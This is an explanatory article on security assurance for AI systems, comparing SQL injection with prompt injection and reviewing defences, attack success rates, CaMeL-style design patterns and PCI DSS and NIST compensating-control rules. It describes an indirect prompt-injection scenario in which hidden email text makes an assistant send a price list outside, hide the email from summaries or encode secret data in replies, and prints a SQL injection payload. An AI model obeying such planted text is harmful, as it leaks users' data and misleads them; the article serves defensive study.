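# Layered Compensating Controls and Attack Prevention in the Security Assurance of AI Systems

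## What do prevention, compensation and assurance mean?

Security assurance is the branch of computer security that deals with showing that a system is secure, as opposed to making it secure. Whoever decides whether a hospital database or an AI assistant is fit to run needs reasons to believe it is secure. With conventional software, the reasons are often that engineers know how an attack works and which measure stops it, and that an auditor can check that the measure is there. This approach works poorly for systems built on large language models, because some attacks on them have no known reliable defence. Developers therefore surround the model with measures that make an attack harder, reveal it or limit its damage, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

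An attack is malicious activity that tries to "collect, disrupt, deny, degrade, or destroy" a system's resources or the information in it, according to a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definition reprinted in a glossary by ASPR, the US health department's emergency-preparedness agency. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attack work, and it exists whether or not anyone exploits it. A threat model describes the attackers the defender has in mind. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes attackers by their goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Every security claim depends on a threat model, even if nobody has written it down. A system that withstands a stranger who can only send it email may be defenceless against an employee who can change its settings, so a buyer learns very little from the word "secure" alone.

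Controls are the measures that a defender puts in place. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, which lists the protections that US federal systems need by default, describes them as safeguards or countermeasures for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. A control can be software, a locked door, or a rule that two people must sign for a payment. This section distinguishes controls by their effect. A preventive control stops an attack from succeeding. Detection reveals an attack that is under way or has ended, and response is what people or programs then do about it, such as cancelling a stolen password. Containment limits what a successful attack can reach, for instance by giving a program an account that can read records but cannot delete them. Detection is much less useful when the harm is quick and irreversible,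 such as when a confidential file leaks a minute before the alert goes off.

### SQL injection and its cure

The standard example of an attack that engineers do know how to prevent is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit foundation that publishes security advice for developers, takes a web page that looks up an account balance by customer name. The careless way to write such a page is to paste whatever the visitor types into a ready-made command. If the visitor types `tom`, the database receives this:

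`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'`

Now a visitor types `tom' or '1'='1` into the same box, and the command becomes:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'`

The visitor's quotation mark ends the name early, and the database runs the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every customer, and the query returns everyone's balance.

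Parameterised queries prevent this attack. The developer writes the whole command in advance, with a question mark in place of the name, and passes the name to the database separately. Given the same hostile input, the database searches for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and finds none. OWASP says the database "will always distinguish between code and data", whatever the visitor types.

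This works without anyone having to recognise an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing the input. Such a control is deterministic, meaning that ordinary software enforces a rule and the result does not depend on a model's output. An older practice is to clean the input with a program that searches for dangerous characters and removes or disarms them, which stops some attacks and misses others. Many of the defences that developers put around language models are probabilistic in a stronger sense. For example, a classifier trained to spot malicious text will catch only some attacks.

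Parameterised queries are real prevention, but they have limits. A question mark can stand in for a customer's name but not for the name of a table or column, so OWASP advises checking those names against a list of permitted values. Nor do parameterised queries stop an attacker who, without injecting anything, requests someone else's record, which the program may be allowed to fetch. They also work only where developers use them. The database MySQL has supported them since 2004, yet two decades later the US cybersecurity agency CISA was still urging software makers to adopt them. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) followed a campaign in which attackers exploited SQL injection in a file-transfer product and affected thousands of organisations. The alert calls input cleaning "brittle" and describes parameterised queries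 as a way to eliminate the entire class of defect. An auditor who finds SQL injection in a product has therefore found a mistake and can ask the manufacturer to correct it.

### Compensating controls and defence in depth

Sometimes an organisation cannot use a control that a security standard requires by default. The set of default controls is called a baseline. NIST publishes three security baselines, for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high harm. An organisation picks the one that matches its system, then adjusts it and records a reason for each control it leaves out. If the protection is still necessary, another control must provide it. NIST currently defines compensating controls as those that an organisation employs "in lieu of the controls in the baselines" and that "provide equivalent or comparable protection".

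The *Control Baselines* gives everyday examples of compensating controls. A small firm may not have enough staff to split a sensitive job between two people, so it audits the work more often or screens its personnel more strictly. In a control room where an automatic screen lock could be dangerous, better physical security can replace it. An older definition, in NIST's glossary entry for *compensating security control*, explicitly allows management and operational measures as well as technical ones. One missing control may need several substitutes. NIST warns that substitutes are not a way to avoid a requirement, and it sets conditions on their use, which a later section covers.

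Defence in depth looks much like compensation. It means using several controls so that the failure of one does not by itself cause a breach. NIST's *defense-in-depth* entry refers to "variable barriers across multiple layers". OWASP's advice on SQL injection is an example. It recommends parameterised queries as the main defence, but also recommends giving the program's database account as few rights as possible and checking input even when queries are parameterised. If a developer forgets to parameterise one query out of hundreds, the account's limited rights restrict what an attacker can take.

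Without the parameterised query, the weak account and the input check would look the same on a diagram of the firm's defences, but their role would change. They would be the only protection against every attack, whereas before they covered occasional slips in a measure that worked. Two measures that make a sensible backup may be a poor substitute, so evidence that they are useful additions does not establish that they are enough on their own.

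Writers on AI security often blur the distinction between prevention and compensation. CISA (2026), announcing guidance on AI agents that it had issued with five other national cyber agencies, listed "layered defense strategies" among the recommendations. The advice is reasonable, but layers around a language model are mostly there because the model lacks anything like a parameterised query. They therefore function as compensating controls and should be held to the stricter test for such controls. NIST's definition requires protection comparable to that of a control in the baseline, but it is not obvious what to compare the layers with when no control exists that would stop the attack.

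### Residual risk, assurance and certification

Some risk remains after every control is in place, and it is usually called residual risk. NIST's *residual risk* entry collects several definitions. In most, it is the risk left after an organisation has applied its controls. In one, from NIST's work on enterprise risk, it is the risk left after responses "have been documented and performed", so a control that is only planned does not reduce it. Risk acceptance is the recorded decision of a responsible person or body to live with a stated residual risk. A website with parameterised queries also carries residual risk, since somebody may have missed a query. The existence of residual risk is therefore no special objection to AI systems, though its size, and how well anybody knows that size, may be.

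Assurance is the reason to believe what a system's owner claims about its security. NIST, adapting an international standard, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a security claim has been or will be achieved. The notes to the definition add that assurance is relative to specific claims and rests on credible evidence, which an engineer's confidence or a long list of products does not provide. An older definition in the same glossary requires only confidence that the controls are "effective in their application", which is easier to meet and can mislead. If a filter's maker promises that it will catch nine in ten malicious messages, and it does, the filter is effective in its application. But a claim that outsiders cannot take over the system behind it is still false, because one malicious message in ten gets through.

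The wording of a claim determines how much evidence it needs. "No outsider can make this system send a file" needs something close to proof. "An outsider who gets through can reach only the files in one folder" is a claim about permissions, and a tester can check it without knowing how often outsiders get through. An assurance case is a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. Certification is a statement by an independent body that something meets specified requirements. It can be part of the evidence, but it covers only those requirements. A reader of a certificate has to look up what the requirements were, and whether they applied to the product or only to how its maker runs the business.

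### The email assistant

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its input, called the prompt, typically contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the request concerns. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent receives a request in plain language, the model turns it into a plan, and the agent carries out the plan through its tools. Prompt injection is an attack in which text that the model processes makes it act against the intent of its operator or user. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a third-party document, such as an email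 or web page.

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and borrows from SQL injection. In both attacks, something that should have been data ends up working as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. Current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, for reasons the next section explains.

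The running example is an assistant that can read an office worker's inbox, search the worker's files and send mail. It resembles the email and calendar assistant that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyse. Its routine tasks include summarising the state of a project and answering a colleague's question from recent correspondence. The user already has every right that the assistant has, and so gains nothing by tricking it. The threat model therefore considers an outside attacker who can only send the user a message.

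Suppose that message contains, in white text on a white background, a request to find the latest price list, send it to an outside address and leave the email out of any summary. When the user asks in the morning what is new, the assistant has to place the stranger's message in the prompt to summarise it. If the model follows the hidden text, the assistant searches the files and sends the price list, using permissions that the user gave it. The attacker has not stolen a password or broken any software, and the summary the user reads omits the email.

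Besides theft, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list other possible aims, such as sending mail in the user's name, for instance to ask a coworker to ignore a security alert, and deleting messages that the user needed to see. Some attacks would not add an action. For example, when the user asks for a reply to a customer, the injection could cause the assistant to encode confidential data in the reply with invisible characters. A user who carefully reads every outgoing email before approving it could still send that one.

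Attackers have begun to try the simpler versions. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. Each email carried a password-protected attachment as bait for the human reader, and hidden instructions that could lead an AI assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. The sample passed reputation checks, partly because it came from a public-sector domain. The campaign shows that the attack is in use, but not how often it works, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The six agencies describe a worse case in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), in which phishing emails cause an agent watching an inbox to download malware.

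The owner of the email assistant can choose from many controls. A filter can look for hidden text before the model reads a message. Logs can reveal an unusual series of file searches, and an administrator can then cut the assistant off. Ordinary software can refuse to send mail to an address that the user has never written to, which doesn't stop the injection but blocks one way of exploiting it. The owner can also remove the assistant's ability to send mail, but this removes much of the reason for having it. David C advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and considering keeping language models out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Since nobody can rule out that a stranger's email will take control of the assistant, the owner needs to justify deploying it.

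## How far can attacks on AI systems be prevented?

The owner of the email assistant would have much less to justify if language models had an equivalent of the parameterised query. That could be a model that never treats hostile text as an instruction, or a system that prevents harm even when an attack fools the model. Nobody has built the first, but engineers can already build the second for some tasks.

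### Why a language model is "inherently confusable"

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces prompt injection to the way a language model works. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. Because the engine already handles instructions and data differently, a parameterised query only has to enforce that distinction.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of it. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve the application. Although the recruiter sees that line as part of the document, it can affect the model's prediction in the same way as the recruiter's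 own words.

Developers can train a model to prioritize the instructions, or mark the untrusted part of the prompt as data. David C describes these methods as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. They make the model less likely to follow the hidden line but do not rule it out. The post therefore compares the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because, on this view, there is nothing in it to repair.

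The premises are right, but they don't prove that prevention is impossible. Training might still produce a behaviour that the designers did not build in. Language models have no built-in rules of grammar, for example, yet they rarely make grammatical mistakes. But training gives no certainty that the behaviour will always occur. A programmer can read the database's code and see why a query parameter never becomes a command, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights and confirm that no email will ever make it search the user's files.

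The post is inconsistent on this point. It says in one place that injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and in another that the risk "can't be mitigated". Only the weaker statement follows from the argument, and it applies to current models. Researchers have tried to build something closer to a parameterised query. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes StruQ, a defence in which ordinary software puts instructions and data into separate channels, and developers train the model to follow instructions only from the designated one. The software enforces this separation, but only training makes the model ignore instructions in the data channel, so the defence can fail.

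Even with a better channel, some user requests would require the model to act on what somebody else wrote. For example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give their email assistant the task of replying to an email with the information its sender asks for. A model that ignored every request in an email could not do this. Whether it should send the sender a delivery date but not a price list depends on what the user would want, and the user may not have said. A database avoids this problem because a programmer decides in advance which part is the command. This difficulty with requests is arguably a stronger reason for pessimism than next-token prediction, because it would apply to any system that takes open-ended requests about other people's text.

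### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Attempts to make models resist prompt injection have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. Developers had mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere instead attacked twelve recent defences with methods tuned to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules.

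Most of the developers originally reported attack success rates near zero. For MetaSecAlign, the reported rate was 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, they found rates as low as 1%. The table shows the share of attacked cases in which their adaptive attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
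|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds instructions that a program has optimised | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Separates the channels and trains the model to respect them | Every case tested |
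| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate model | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a dummy task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions in two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Human attackers were even more successful than the automated search. More than 500 people took part in an online contest against some of the defences. On a selection of scenarios that both attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Many of the successful texts were not obviously harmful, so a detector could not have flagged them without also blocking more legitimate messages.

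These rates do not predict how likely a single hostile email is to succeed. Nasr and colleagues allowed the attackers plenty of computing power and many attempts, and in the tests of detectors the attack program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger emailing an office worker would not get this feedback, but may be able to get a copy of the same filter and rehearse against it first. The attacks that succeeded 76% of the time against MELON also used no knowledge of the defence. The team aimed to test whether each defence could be relied on at all, not to measure how much effort it would take to break. The results show that fixed tests had badly overstated the protection, but not that every possible defence will fail. All twelve defences tested depended on how a trained model responded to the attacker's text.

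### What current models achieve

Newer models resist injection better, partly because developers now train them against attackers that improve too. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built for this purpose. It also reports that OpenAI's latest models had "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that the scores had too little room left to rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, gives a defender success rate of 99.79% per query against indirect injection, which means that roughly one attempt in 500 got through. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 96.23%.

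The success rate per attempt understates the risk when attackers can try again. The same card reports an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. The test used 1,810 attacks selected from contests held earlier in 2026 and covered coding, tool use and control of a computer. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in one generation, but an attacker with 15 attempts would still succeed about one time in twelve.

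Neither test meets the standard that Nasr and colleagues proposed. OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach both to train and to test the model, so the internal score partly measures resistance to a kind of attacker the model was trained against. Outsiders wrote the contest attacks, but they did so months before the model's release and probably did not adapt the attacks to it.

Anthropic has also reported low attack success rates. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card, adaptive attacks on coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% with 200 attempts allowed per scenario, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that the related Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

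A low attack success rate on one kind of task may be a poor guide to the rate on another. VentureBeat compared the results in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every scenario had been equally easy to attack, a 17.8% chance per attempt would have produced a success rate above 98% within 20 attempts. The lower figure after 200 suggests that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so an owner would need to know which kind the email assistant resembles.

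The choice of model also affects how often attacks succeed. In the October 2026 news report *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, 鲍 writes that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on OpenAI's indirect injection test, and that GPT-6 Luna, which serves ChatGPT's free users, scored 95.80%. If GPT-6 Astra took the same test, attacks on these two models succeeded more than ten times as often as attacks on Astra. Newer models are not always more resistant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's report of "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in the November models, for which the company partly compensated by adjusting what they refuse. Jailbreaks and injections are different attacks, but both exploit the model's response to hostile text.

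A system that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable to a new one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. According to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026), an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against this mode and recorded a success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then devised a targeted attack that worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. Both results can be correct, because the 720 runs covered only attacks the firm had thought of.

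Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a contest in November 2026 in which participants made 5.7 million attempts to break leading models and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Attacks succeeded against all 24 ranked models, at rates from 0.3% for the most resistant to 11.4% for the least. These figures combine different kinds of attack, so they don't measure injection alone.

If attacks on the email assistant succeeded at a rate like GPT-6 Astra's, 0.21% per attempt, most casual attackers would fail. But that rate would be a poor basis for claiming that outsiders cannot make the assistant send a file. Someone who emailed 1,000 users could expect to succeed about twice, if the emails were as effective as the attacks in OpenAI's test.

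### CaMeL and the fixed plan

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, is designed to prevent harm even when an attacker fools a model. Five of its designers later co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*. The system works out what the assistant will do before the assistant reads anything an attacker could have written.

Suppose the user says, "Send Tom the delivery date from Anna's latest email." A planning model sees this request and nothing else. It answers with a short program, which in simplified form might look like this:

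```
email = latest_email(sender = "Anna")
date = ask_reader("What is the delivery date?", email)
send_email(to = "Tom", body = date)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. At the second line, it passes Anna's email to another model, the reader, which can process text but has no tools. The software stores the reader's answer under the name `date`. The planning model can refer to that name but never receives the answer itself, so text in the email cannot reach the model that chooses the actions.

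In the third part of the design, each value carries a record of where it came from and who may see it, and anything the system derives from the value inherits the record. Before the software sends the email, it compares the record with a policy, which might, for example, allow material from internal correspondence to go only to colleagues. If Tom works elsewhere, the software can refuse to send the date or ask the user first.

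Suppose that Anna's email contains hidden text asking the assistant to find the latest price list and send it to an outside address. The reader may try to follow this instruction, but it has no tool for searching files. The program has no line that searches for a price list, and it uses the address for Tom that the user supplied. The theft therefore fails however the attacker words the text, just as SQL injection fails against a parameterised query. The design fully prevents this theft as long as the software works as intended and the user really made the request.

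The guarantee covers the choice of actions and, if the policy is right, the movement of data, but not whether the content is true. Hidden text could make the reader return the wrong date or an entirely different message, and Tom would receive it in the user's name. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example of a calendar assistant that plans to email today's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the email.

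Other gaps depend on the request. If the user asks the assistant to write to whatever address appears in Anna's email, an attacker who controls the email also chooses the recipient. Only the policy can then block the message, and a carelessly written policy will let the data through. A user who copies text from a website into the request may also give the planning model hostile instructions directly.

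The protection makes the system less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues measured this loss on AgentDojo. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss is modest, but it is an average over one set of tasks, and it would be larger for an assistant if most of its users' requests did not suit a fixed plan.

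*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* groups CaMeL with Fides, a similar system that tracks labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness through an agent's planning. These labels tend to spread, because anything a system computes from an untrusted email also becomes untrusted. After a few hours, an assistant might have little information left that it is allowed to act on. Researchers have therefore also looked for more permissive ways of tracking information that would block fewer legitimate tasks.

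### Design patterns and the email assistant

The idea behind CaMeL also has simpler forms. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns for agents, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current class of language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do.

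The action-selector pattern is the strictest. The model translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the result. Nothing in an email can influence it, but an email assistant built this way could not summarise the inbox after opening it. The plan-then-execute pattern lets the agent see results, but only after it has fixed its list of actions. In the dual LLM pattern, a model with tools directs a second model without tools, which reads the untrusted text. The first model refers to the second model's answers by variable name and never sees their contents. The code-then-execute pattern turns the plan into a program, as CaMeL does.

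The map-reduce pattern suits jobs that involve many documents. The system gives each document to a separate reader, restricts each reader's answer, for instance to yes or no, and then combines the answers. If the user wants to send this month's invoices to the accounting department, a hostile file can at most cause the system to count it as an invoice. The last pattern, context minimisation, removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its reply. This protects a shop's chatbot from hostile customers but does little for the email assistant, whose user has no reason to attack it.

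The patterns affect some of the assistant's functions much more than others. The assistant can still answer a request for the state of a project. Its plan is to search for the relevant emails, have a reader summarise them and show the user the result. The stranger's hidden text can no longer cause the assistant to send the price list, though it can still falsify the summary. If each email has its own reader, and ordinary software combines the answers, the hostile email can falsify only its own part of the summary. However, the summary is worse overall because no model reads the emails together.

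The assistant can also still handle a request to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, provided that its plan can repeat a step for each person on a list it has not yet compiled. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the loss small for most uses of such an assistant, because its actions and their order should rarely depend on untrusted data.

Replying to an email with the information its sender wants is harder to protect. Even if the assistant always reads the email, searches recent correspondence and sends a reply in that order, the sender's text determines what it searches for, and a hidden line can ask for more than the visible message does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed plan does not prevent this, so the reply could still contain hidden confidential data. A policy like CaMeL's could forbid the assistant to send internal material outside the company, but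 a useful answer to a customer usually consists of internal material. The owner would have to disable these replies for outside senders or restrict the search to a folder whose contents anyone may see.

Some requests do not fit a fixed plan. If the user says, "Deal with whatever came in overnight," the right actions depend on what the emails contain. The planner has to read them to choose the actions, and reading them exposes it to attack. An agent that watches the inbox while the user sleeps has the same problem. Developers are moving towards such products. For example, an appendix that OpenAI added to its system card in late September 2026 describes "dots", always-on agents "built to handle everything". The claim that secure patterns sacrifice little usefulness holds better for an assistant that carries out specific orders.

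David C recommends a simpler rule, which came out of an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An outsider can send the user a message but cannot search the user's files or send mail in the user's name, so after reading an outsider's email, the assistant should only be able to show the user text.

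The rule is easy to explain, and an administrator can enforce it with ordinary permissions. It allows less than CaMeL does, because it removes privileges from the whole assistant rather than only from the reader. After reading a stranger's email, the assistant could draft a reply using what the email said, but it could not look anything up or send the reply. If a morning summary included one message from outside, the whole session would drop to an outsider's privileges, and the assistant would have to start a new session before its next task. After reading a colleague's email, it could keep whatever access the colleague has, such as to a shared folder, provided that the email really came from the colleague.

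A fixed plan or a short list of tools does not make every allowed action safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a file-organising assistant that has committed to two harmless-looking commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An attacker could use an injection to make those commands find a sensitive file and move it to a public network drive. Anyone who claims that an attack is impossible has to check what the permitted actions can do together when the attacker chooses their inputs.

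### Certified robustness in image classifiers

Researchers have been trying to prevent attacks on image classifiers for longer than they have been trying to prevent prompt injection, and the history is similar. An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "stop sign", to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives the wrong label. Nasr and colleagues recall that variants of known, simple attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences, and that training on fixed sets of attacks did not protect against new ones. Training in which the attack improves alongside the model did make models meaningfully more robust, but only to the kinds of attack that the training covered.

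Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a classifier *f* will give a particular image *x* the same label after any alteration *δ* of size at most *ε*, so that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*). Unlike a good test result, the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within that size. It is of little use if the original label is wrong, because it ensures only that the label will not change.

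Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain such a guarantee. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent label. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning label has probability *p* greater than one half, no alteration smaller than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*) can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The system can only estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

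The guarantee covers only small changes. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the limit is about 1.16 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values. If an attacker altered all of them equally, the guarantee would cover a change of about 0.003 in each, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A sticker on a real stop sign would far exceed the limit. Adding more noise raises the limit, but it also makes pictures harder to classify, so the system makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

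Certificates of this kind have therefore not solved the wider problem. In 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues still called adversarial examples an open problem after more than a decade of research. The method is also hard to apply to email, because the attacker writes the whole message and does not need to stay close to a harmless original. Some researchers are nevertheless trying to extend the idea to agents. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, includes a provable defence meant to keep an agent's choice of action stable when someone injects text.

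For an assistant that reads many documents, a more natural measure of the attack is the number of documents the attacker controls. Suppose the user asks for a delivery date that appears in nine emails. A separate reader extracts the date from each email, and ordinary software returns the most common one. If eight emails give the same date, a hostile ninth cannot change the answer, whatever it contains. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can send five of the nine emails, or if the hostile email is the only one on the subject.

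## When do security standards accept a compensating control?

Security standards have long let organisations replace a control they cannot use, and some specify in detail what the replacement must achieve. The payment card industry has the most explicit rules. US federal agencies follow a looser procedure from NIST, and a draft European standard (covered in a later section) has its own rule on alternative measures. The card industry and NIST developed their rules for conventional systems, where people usually know which control is missing and what it would have done, but nobody can name the control that is missing for prompt injection.

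### The payment card rules

The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) publishes PCI DSS, a security standard for organisations that handle card data. *PCI DSS v4.0.1*, published in June 2024, has twelve main requirements, covering subjects such as network security, stored account data and access. An organisation normally does what each requirement prescribes, but Appendix B describes when it may use a compensating control instead.

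The organisation must first document a legitimate technical or business constraint that prevents it from meeting the requirement. In an interview on PCI SSC's blog, Lauren Holloway, the Council's director of data security standards, gave the common example of an old system that its owner cannot update.

The control must then pass several tests, which WithPCI's *Appendix B Compensating Controls*, an unofficial copy of the text, reproduces in full. The control has to meet the "intent and rigor" of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defence, enough to offset the risk the requirement was meant to address. Appendix B does not define or quantify "similar". For the intent, it refers readers to the objective stated with most requirements and to a note on purpose for the others.

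A compensating control must also go "above and beyond" the rest of the standard, so an organisation gets no credit for something it has to do anyway. In Appendix B's example, administrators' passwords must be encrypted when sent over the network. A firm that cannot encrypt them cannot compensate by using complex passwords and locking accounts after several wrong guesses, because the standard already requires both measures and neither would hinder an eavesdropper who has read the password off the network. The firm may, however, count a control that the standard requires only in some other area, and it may combine existing controls with new ones.

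A compensating control also has to address the additional risk that comes from not meeting the requirement, and it has to work both now and in the future. A firm that skipped a task two quarters ago cannot make up for it with a compensating control today. Holloway said the Council had never intended such retroactive use, and that version 4.0 only made this clear.

The organisation fills in a six-field worksheet, reproduced in WithPCI's *Appendix C Compensating Controls Worksheet*, for every affected requirement. An assessor examines each compensating control at every annual assessment, and the organisation must keep it effective between assessments. PCI SSC's *Will the PCI Security Standards Council "approve" my organization's implementation* (2012) leaves approval to the assessor rather than the Council, whose staff are not on site and cannot see the rest of the organisation's security.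 Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about the same control, and Appendix B warns that a control that works in one environment may not work in another.

### A vulnerability without a patch

In a worked example in Appendix B, a company has a system with a vulnerability that attackers can exploit over the network, and the vendor has not yet released a security update. The company compensates with three measures. It divides its internal network into segments to cut most machines off from the vulnerable one. It allows only devices that need the vulnerable interface to connect to it, and identifies them by their network or hardware addresses. An intrusion detection or prevention system monitors all traffic to the interface.

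A completed worksheet for this case might look as follows. The compensating controls come from Appendix B, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Constraint | The vendor has not released an update |
| Compensating controls | Segmentation, restricted access and traffic monitoring |
| Objective | Attackers cannot exploit known vulnerabilities |
| Additional risk | Someone who controls a permitted device can still reach the flaw |
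| Validation | A tester tries to connect from other devices, then attacks from a permitted one to see whether the monitoring reveals it |
| Maintenance | Staff review the list of permitted devices every month and install the update when it arrives |

These measures protect less than a patch, which would stop every attacker. An intruder who has taken over a permitted device, or can imitate its address, only has to get past the monitoring. "Similar" evidently allows some remaining risk. But the assessor knows what the patch would have done and can describe the attackers whom the substitutes fail to stop. It also helps that only a few devices need to use the interface, so the restriction causes the company little inconvenience.

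### The customised approach

PCI DSS v4 also offers a customised approach, which firms often confuse with compensating controls. A firm uses a compensating control because it cannot meet a requirement as written, whereas a firm using the customised approach could meet the requirement but chooses to reach its stated objective another way.

Holloway used the standard's requirement 5.3.1, on malware, to show how a firm can combine the options. If a documented business reason prevents one type of server from meeting the requirement, the firm might use a compensating control there. On other machines it might meet the objective with a new way of detecting malware, and on the rest it might do what the requirement prescribes.

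In June 2026, PCI SSC announced guidance on the two options. The Council considers the customised approach suitable only for "risk-mature" organisations, which have dedicated risk management staff and can design, document, test and maintain their own controls. For both options, the documents must make sense without unwritten explanations, or an assessor may be unable to confirm that the control works. An assessor who helped to design a control is not allowed to assess it. The guidance adds no new requirements, according to *PCI DSS* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Forvis Mazars.

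If a customised control does not meet its objective, the firm cannot add a compensating control to cover the shortfall. Holloway reasoned that the firm chose the control itself, so no outside constraint forced the shortfall.

### The US federal procedure

NIST treats compensating controls as part of tailoring, the process in which an organisation adapts a baseline set of controls to its own system. An organisation typically replaces a baseline control because the control is technically infeasible, costs too much for what it achieves or interferes with the organisation's work. It cannot replace a control in this way if a law or government policy requires that control.

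The organisation first looks for a substitute in NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and may turn to other sources only if the catalogue has nothing suitable. It then explains why it could not implement the original control and how the substitute satisfies the security requirement. Finally, it assesses the risk of relying on the substitute and accepts that risk. The organisation records its reasoning in the system's security plan, and its responsible officials approve the plan.

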